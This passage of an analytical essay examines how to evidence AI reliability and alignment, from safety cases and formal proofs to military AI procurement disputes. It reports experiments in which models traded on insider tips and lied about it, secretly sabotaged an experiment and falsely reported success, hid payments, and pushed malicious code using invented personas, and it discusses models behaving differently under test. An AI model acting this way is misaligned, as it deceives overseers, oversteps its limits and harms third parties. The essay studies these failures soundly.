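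Khlaaf and Myers West expect several kinds of harm from lowering safety thresholds to move faster. Officers may approve a system because its paperwork contains familiar words such as "safety case". Commercial models give enemies new ways to attack, such as tampering with the training data or parameters. Errors can also build up from one step to the next. In their account of Israel's war in Gaza, which draws on press reports, foundation models helped to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, and the results could feed other software that recommended targets. Another program used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were nearby, but did not account for children without phones. If four such steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West also fear that standards this low would spread to policing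 and energy supply, and that the United States would lose the military advantage it hoped to gain by moving quickly.

They want legislatures, courts and civil society to set thresholds for AI, including how many deaths are tolerable and whose safety counts. Meanwhile, armed forces would keep their existing standards and test each system for its specific job, with field trials under realistic conditions. They concede that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades.

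Their argument about evidence is strong, and it doesn't depend on their view of the industry's motives. Their account of the consequences is less well supported. They give no failure rates, so readers can't tell how far the systems they criticise fall short of military standards. They also dismiss the arms race as unsubstantiated, so they hardly consider the harm that waiting could do. Coldicutt and colleagues, who reviewed 333 sources, have similar doubts about assurance in civilian infrastructure.

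### Comparing the model with the person it replaces

If nurses set a deadly rate once in 20,000 infusions and a model does so once in 100,000, a hospital that rejects the model for missing a target of one in a million will have more deaths than one that uses it.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject this comparison. They say that safety standards concern the harm a system causes, not how well it does its job, and that AI fails in ways unpredictably different from people's. The point about standards seems weak, because a fatal dose is a harm whether a person or a model sets it. The point about different failures is much stronger. Wards have adapted to human mistakes over decades, so a colleague will often notice a rate ten times the usual one. A colleague might miss a model's odder mistakes, and the model could repeat them with every similar patient in every hospital that uses it.

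Even someone who accepts the comparison with human error rates still has to test the model. Showing that it fails less often than once in 20,000 infusions would take about 60,000 trials without a failure. The hospital would also need to know the nurses' true error rate, which is difficult when many errors go unrecorded. The human error rate is a useful comparison when a machine takes over the same amount of work, but it can't replace a limit on total harm. If human analysts pick 30 targets a day and get 10% wrong, they cause three wrongful strikes a day, while software that picks 300 and gets 5% wrong causes 15.

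### Building limits around the model

An obvious way for engineers to handle an unpredictable component is to put a predictable one around it. The hospitals could let the model propose any rate and rely on the cut-off to block the deadly ones. The safety case would then rest mainly on a simple device that passes 3,000 trials, and the developer could update the model without repeating the trials. Sardana's payment systems use the same idea, with fixed rules taking over when the model's output is in doubt.

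This works less well than it first appears to, because how reliable the cut-off must be depends on how often it has to act. In the earlier example, it faced 100 emergencies a year and let through one overdose in ten years. If the model proposed deadly rates in 10,000 infusions a year, the same cut-off would let through about ten overdoses a year. The hospitals would therefore still have to measure the model's failure rate, though only roughly, and check it again after each update. That is much easier than showing fewer than one failure in a million.

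The cut-off on the morphine rate also protects only against dangers its designers could express as a number. A rate that suits a large man may kill a frail woman, and a maximum low enough for her would leave him in pain. The cut-off does nothing for a patient who gets too little. In defence, software can block strikes on a list of known hospitals and schools, but no simple measurement would reveal that a family home had been wrongly labelled a command post. Such limits can therefore make a strong safety case for a model that controls a motor or a payment, but a much weaker one for a model that gives advice or identifies people.

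### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024 researchers, including some at the UK's AI Security Institute, have drafted safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the idea in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues welcome the attempt but think the drafts leave out much of what made safety cases work. In a typical draft, the developer argues after training that a model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous abilities. Aerospace engineers would argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to decisions made throughout its design that make a crash unlikely, not just to the lack of crashes in testing.

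Khlaaf and Myers West make a harsher criticism, objecting that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set targets. They argue that the target should come from outside and the safety case should show that the system meets it.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a better version. Its top claim is that a model does not lead to catastrophe in a stated setting. Below that are two dangers: that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each danger, the developer has to describe controls during development, at release and afterwards, such as removing weapons information from the training data and monitoring what the released model produces. The sketch often has "X%" where a measured result should go.

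Blanks are reasonable in a sketch, but the maker of the cut-off can fill in the equivalent blanks with a few weeks' work. Feakins and colleagues do cite one figure, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, which reported cutting a model's rate of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If scheming counts as a failure, a rate just under 1% would barely reach level 2 on the industrial scale. The figure also comes from artificial tests, and there is evidence that some models behave differently when tested.

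Safety cases can also become a way to justify a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence from the start of development, and that engineers have long called the other kind "paper safety". For now, the adapted safety case is most useful for showing what a developer doesn't know, though it can't supply the missing failure rates.

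### Proofs about programs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input at once, whereas tests check inputs one at a time. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company and Theorem, a verification firm, have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

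The project started from existing tests that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers turned the expected behaviour in each test into a precise mathematical statement, called a specification. Each specification required the program to finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries, and the work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines.

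The proofs apply to the libraries as part of test programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. They don't rule out other bugs, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the verification firm Cryspen reports the same pattern across several projects over a decade. Large verified components stayed free of bugs while errors kept appearing in the unverified code around them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the right specification. It is easy to specify that the pump's motor never delivers more than five millilitres an hour, but hard to specify that the patient gets enough morphine and no more.

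Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The great attraction of this method is that people can trust the result without trusting Claude. But an accepted proof gives nobody grounds to trust Claude at anything else, since Claude might have produced a thousand faulty proofs for each one that Rocq accepted. If Claude writes the cut-off's software along with a proof that the motor always stops at the maximum, the hospitals have good reason to rely on that software, but they have no checker to reject a bad dose if Claude then picks one for a patient.

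Proving that the model's doses were right would require a mathematical definition of the right dose for any patient, and then a proof about a function with billions of parameters. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, partly because engineers have long doubted that the methods were practical even for simpler software. Claude's proofs have weakened that reason considerably. But the hospitals still have no definition of the right dose, so for now proofs are more useful for the cut-off than for the model it restrains.

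## The view that a reliable system must also be shown to be aligned

The cut-off on the morphine pump works the same way whether or not an engineer is watching, so bench tests are good evidence of how it will work on the ward. A trained AI system might not be so consistent. If it can tell an inspection from ordinary work, and different behaviour gets better results in each, a long clean record under inspection may be poor evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Some regulators and AI researchers therefore want evidence of alignment as well as reliability, to show whether a system will still keep to the rules when breaking one would get the job done.

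Jonathan Hall made this argument early and clearly in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech about trading. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. He was describing systems firms might build one day, and stressed that he wasn't seeing them in the market yet.

### Two imaginary traders

Hall distinguished model failure from misspecification. In a model failure, the system doesn't do what someone asked. His example is an image classifier that recognises a panda, but confidently labels it a gibbon after researchers change the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A tiny change in prices might flip a trading system from buying to selling, and its manager would struggle to tell whether it had made a mistake or found something important. In a misspecification, the system does what someone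 asked, but they asked for the wrong thing, as with the clinic's waiting times. Firms ask traders to make money, which is usually but not always compatible with the stable market and fair prices that the public wants.

Hall illustrated this with two imaginary systems. One, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth, buys it when the price is below that estimate and sells it when the price is above. This pushes prices towards fair value, so the trades that make Val money mostly benefit the public too. He worried mainly that Val would make sudden, inexplicable mistakes or fail to adapt when conditions changed. Its managers could refine it by having people choose the better of two proposed actions, but he warned that nobody would then know exactly what goal it had learned.

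"Flo" studies the other traders instead. If an asset is already cheap but Flo predicts that funds will have to sell more of it, Flo sells too, and the price moves further from fair value. Hall feared that such a system might learn that it earns most during turmoil, and so act to make a shock worse. Its behaviour on a quiet day would not reveal this, and its owner would consider it reliable because it would be making money.

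Human traders face the same temptation, and regulators restrain them with rules against market abuse. Hall proposed training systems like Flo on those rules. He took the idea from a method that Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Each firm would fit the rules to its own model, correct the training whenever the model departed from the regulator's intent, and repeat the training so that later training didn't erase it. The firm would then have to test whether the system valued compliance itself or had merely learned not to get caught. Hall suggested stress tests that search for hidden incentives, but he didn't explain how to tell the two apart.

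### Why the motive matters

Suppose a breach of the rules would earn Flo's owner £2 million, the fine is £10 million and the regulator detects one breach in ten. The expected fine is £1 million, so the owner gains £1 million on average from the breach. If the regulator also takes back the £2 million whenever it detects the breach, the average gain is still £800,000. A system that only weighs expected penalties would therefore commit the breach, while one that values the rule would exclude it before comparing profits, whatever the chance of detection.

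The regulator could raise the fine to £30 million. The expected fine would then be £3 million and both systems would obey, which might reasonably be all a bank cares about. But heavier fines also make concealment more valuable. If the penalty-weighing system found a way to halve its chance of detection, its expected fine would fall to £1.5 million and the breach would be profitable again.

Testing has a similar problem. During an inspection the chance of detection is close to 100%, so with the original fine a breach would lose about £8 million, and the system obeys. It could pass 3,000 inspected trials, which by the earlier formula would put its rate of breaches below about one in a thousand, but it could still break the rule at every unobserved opportunity. Inspection makes the trials unlike real use. Developers face the same difficulty in training, because they can penalise only the breaches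 they notice. A system that learns to obey the rule only where the grader can see gets the same marks as one that learns to obey it everywhere.

### Finance as a test case

Hall argued in a later webinar, described in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, that finance is a good place to test alignment because its rules are already written down. If developers can't align a system with those rules, he saw little hope of aligning it with human morals, which are much harder to specify. Financial rules are perhaps less clear than this suggests. For example, the ban on market manipulation covers orders that give a misleading impression of supply or demand, and someone has to judge which orders do. Hall also said that the manager who deploys a trading algorithm is responsible if it breaks the rules.

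In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Firms have since given AI more to do. In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in which 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% with broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

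Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve everything an AI agent does, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. If she is right, a bank that uses agents relies on them to respect limits when nobody is checking. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents have illustrated how difficult agents are to align and control. The Bank also worries that agents could cause trouble together even if each one meets its own objective.

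### What alignment would demand

Flo's case suggests that an aligned system would have to follow the purpose of a rule, since no rule book can list every way to distort a market. If the rules forbid large orders that a trader intends to cancel, a system that follows only the wording might mislead other traders with many small orders that it also plans to cancel.

Purposes are sometimes unclear, so the system would also have to report its uncertainty. A trading system that can't determine whether an order would mislead people should refer the order to a compliance officer. Software that advises on insulin should alert the patient when a blood sugar reading looks implausible instead of calculating a precise dose from it.

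An aligned system would have to accept being stopped. Hall wanted every trading algorithm to have a kill switch, but a system that pursues only profit loses money when someone uses the switch, which gives it a reason to avoid being stopped. The system should also fail a task rather than break a limit, because if finishing the task is the only way to succeed, every limit is an obstacle. A military drone that can't confirm its target should return without striking, and the people who train and command it have to treat that as an acceptable result.

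Finally, the system would have to act the same way whether or not it is being observed. Otherwise, nobody could check whether it meets the other demands, because a test would show only how it behaves in tests.

These demands can conflict. A system that is confident its owner is breaking the law might conclude that the law's purpose requires it to continue after the owner tells it to stop. In most workplaces, the system should probably refuse further help and report the problem through an agreed channel, which someone has to set up beforehand.

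Some developers have written similar demands into public documents. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to secretly sabotage its assigned work, not to deceive the people it works for, and to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) judge models against these lines in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, and note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. Users can learn from such a document what the developer wants, but they need other evidence to know whether training achieved it.

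### Experiments on rule-breaking under pressure

In 2023 Apollo Research had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm. Apollo gave the model a tip about an unannounced merger and told it that its manager disapproved of insider trading. Without being told to break the law or lie, the model traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs, then usually gave the manager a different reason for the trade.

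In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy tested a range of models in a related scenario. Each model played the head of a financial firm who could use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how often they took the money. When the expected profit or the regulation changed, their choices shifted in the directions economic theory predicts. A system that weighs penalties would behave roughly this way, although a model playing a chief executive may only be imitating what it has read about such people.

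In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues tested whether models would go along with a mistaken medical request. They asked five models to write advice telling patients to switch from one drug to another because of new side effects, but the two names belonged to the same drug. Three OpenAI models complied every time, and the lowest compliance rate was 42%, for a model from Meta. A test of medical knowledge would have missed the problem, because the models could match such names correctly. A few extra sentences of instruction largely solved it. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first, OpenAI's models refused and gave the right reason in up to 94% of cases.

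All these models are now old, and in 2026 Lynch and colleagues ran simulations with newer ones. In one scenario, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment, but the project's leader had decided to go ahead. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did so, though many interfered openly. Because each model had only 20 runs, any one of those ten could still interfere secretly as much as 14% of the time.

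In another scenario, GPT-5.5 was an assistant on the laptop of a founder closing down his company. It sent 11 investors a payment figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, then drafted a reply to one of them that left out a $35,000 transfer to the founder. At his request, it also removed the transfer from the company's records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board meeting minutes. In another run, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it secretly warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Because the model sometimes obeyed too much and sometimes too little, an owner could not safely fix the problem just by making it more obedient.

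### The incident of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was then its normal practice. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

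In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or told it not to. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. This helps explain the behaviour, but the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had what it needed.

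Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated person. If it attacked only because it believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. To the model's notes on its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

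Five of the six other models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This is strong evidence against relying on interviews to judge a model, because a model can answer correctly about a rule and then break it during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. It gave many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's instructions for an AI assistant, though plenty of real programmers use such instructions. The researchers found no comparably bad arguments that the maintainer was real. The errors all favoured continuing the task. But the researchers admit that without details of the model's training, they have only indirect evidence for the cause.

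They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Attempted an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
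| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but the scores mean different things. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if it were more capable or the target were easier. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fake.

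Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from this suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two. So the newer models' results are encouraging, but a bank or a hospital can't yet use them to predict how those models would behave at work.

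### Objections and replies

Many of these scenarios are artificial. Lynch and colleagues looked for situations in which models would misbehave, adjusting the situations until some models did, and they warn readers not to rank models by the results. AISI's test combined unusual permissions with a very hard task, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Such experiments can show that a model can misbehave in a certain way, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so in a bank.

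Still, the people whom Mythos 5 targeted in July were real. Järviniemi and colleagues also argue that bad behaviour should count as evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation, partly because some models claim to be in a simulation during real use. That seems right, because an agent that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real is dangerous if it can talk itself out of that belief. Researchers can also make the tests more realistic. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes a setup that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

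Another complaint is that "misalignment" is a new name for ordinary bugs and careless operation. Anthropic found that in some other incidents during cyber tests, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when it was online. The company described one of these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, according to Forkast. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run its agents without restricting their network access. If AISI had taken ordinary precautions, nobody outside it would have noticed anything.

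The replay experiment answers part of this well. A model that attacks after reading 16 corrections is not just misinformed, so the operator can't fix it by supplying better information. Lynch and colleagues similarly distinguish a model that misses a harm from one that recognises it and goes ahead, because the two need different safeguards. Cutting off the network is also a better remedy in a test than in real work, where a trading agent has to reach the market and an agent that pays bills has to reach the bank account.

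Both explanations can be true of the same event. OpenAI's account of its own security incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has headings on misaligned behaviour in training, gaps in safeguards and difficult tasks "without a safe exit", where a model has no acceptable way to fail. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

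The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed measure of alignment. An engineer can require the maker of a cut-off to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 trials, but has no equivalent figure for alignment in general. AISI (2026) includes respect for limits in its definition, but researchers have to choose which limits to test. That choice affects the result, since GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack in the hacking challenges, yet helped the founder hide a payment. Wording matters too. Järviniemi and colleagues found a clear gap between words and actions in six models when they asked whether an attack would do harm, but in three when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. Much of the evidence about motives also comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

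Hall would presumably answer that a bank can start with particular rules, since it can define and count breaches of a trading rule. The bank could also vary how likely detection appears to be. Suppose it gives a system 1,000 simulated opportunities to break a rule while supervisors appear to record every trade, and another 1,000 while the recording appears to have failed. If the system breaks the rule twice in the first set and 40 times in the second, it is responding to the risk of being caught. Equally low counts would be some evidence that the system values the rule, but only if it believed that the recording had failed, which becomes harder to arrange as models suspect tests more often.

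## Whether the maker or the military user sets the limits

Everyone accepts that regulators write the rules for banks, so a bank can count how often a trading system breaks one. The Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree on who writes the rules for military AI. Anthropic sold the Pentagon its language model, Claude, on terms that forbade two uses. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the two have been in court since March 2026.

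### Military uses and the rules that cover them

Much military AI does the same work as AI in large companies, such as predicting which engine parts will fail or planning deliveries. Intelligence staff use it to translate intercepted calls and summarise reports. Closer to combat, programs such as Maven pick out vehicles and buildings in images and suggest targets. The US military confirmed that it used AI tools in the Iran conflict and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News.

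Some weapons already choose targets themselves. A Patriot air-defence battery can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. Both look for a few distinctive signals, which is much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian.

The main American rules on such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon overhauled in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defences against sudden attack are exempt. The directive doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot, so Anthropic's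 ban on lethal autonomous warfare was stricter than American policy.

The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on people, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements about targets it hasn't found yet, which requires predicting how it will behave. The weapon's reliability therefore affects whether its use is lawful.

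The European Union's AI Act adds no limits here, because it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But if a police force later adopts an army's image recognition software for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

### From contract talks to a government-wide ban

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses that its commercial terms restricted, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The military terms had always prohibited lethal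 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed the Pentagon to defend the limits in detail, which he said came from knowing how the models behave and fail. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

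Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the government would be calling Anthropic a security risk while treating Claude as essential.

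Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. His formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here."

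### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Includes manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
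| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March, and the government appealed a week later, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation. It weighed "contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

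In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had imposed the penalties without first giving the company a proper chance to respond. She also found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, so only the wider penalties were unlawful.

The D.C. Circuit didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this reading, shaping Claude's behaviour through training can count as manipulation even if Anthropic has the best intentions. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

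Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, taking "manipulate" to mean deceptive, subversive acts because the statute lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

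On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later 17 former officials who had served under both parties, including former intelligence chief Avril Haines, filed a supporting brief arguing that the Pentagon had announced the punishment on social media before producing a justification (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

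The Pentagon is already replacing Claude. On 31 August it announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Claude to other models by 10 September, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that he expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even if Anthropic won its court case completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to take Claude back.

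### The Pentagon's case

If Anthropic decides which lawful operations Claude may support, it makes part of American military policy without answering to the people who bear the consequences. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can vote out Anthropic's board. With several suppliers, officers might also have to remember what each program may do, and a supplier could change its terms when its management changed.

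The Pentagon also considers a supplier's veto dangerous in itself. Michael recalled a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. That would be useless to a ship's crew with missiles a minute away. He was alarmed, too, when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas took the worry seriously and wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make operations fail (New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

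Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes a more moderate version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a mission-critical supplier taking the business and keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

The democratic argument is strong, and Amodei accepted much of it when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The evidence that Anthropic might interrupt an operation is much weaker. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not access Claude once it was running on military systems. Anthropic could not see the military's questions, alter the model or shut it down. Its two limits were contractual promises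 that it had no technical means to enforce. Before the ban, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation his executive had asked about.

The majority in Washington replied that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic trains each one. This is a reasonable point, since training could give a model a reluctance that nobody notices until a battle. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The worry is a better reason to test every release and keep several suppliers than to exclude one company. Michael himself called relying on a single model a mistake.

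The designation was also an odd way to guard against sabotage. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* notes that under section 3252, a contractor could still use Claude to write software for a national security system. A saboteur could do more lasting damage through that software than through a chatbot.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei told the Pentagon that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond what Claude could do reliably, given how grave a mistake would be. Anthropic's argument resembles a pump maker's warning that its pump isn't safe for children, because the maker has seen the tests and knows where the product fails. Aircraft makers also set maximum loads for military transport planes, and this isn't seen as taking command of the air force.

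At the hearing in May, the judges who later ruled for the Pentagon also questioned the model's reliability. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, while Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). They took unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason not to let the model choose whom to kill.

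But aircraft makers can support a load limit with measurements. Anthropic's position would be stronger if it published failure rates for the tasks it ruled out and stated what rate would persuade it to lift the ban.

Anthropic argues that surveillance law is out of date. American agencies can buy phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. If an analyst needed a day to work out one person's habits, friends and politics from these records, a thousand analysts could cover about 250,000 people a year, so the government would have to choose whom to investigate. A language model could analyse every adult's records under the same law.

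Such a program would also produce many false accusations. If it screened 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists, caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 300,000 innocent people. Only about 1% of the people it flagged would be terrorists.

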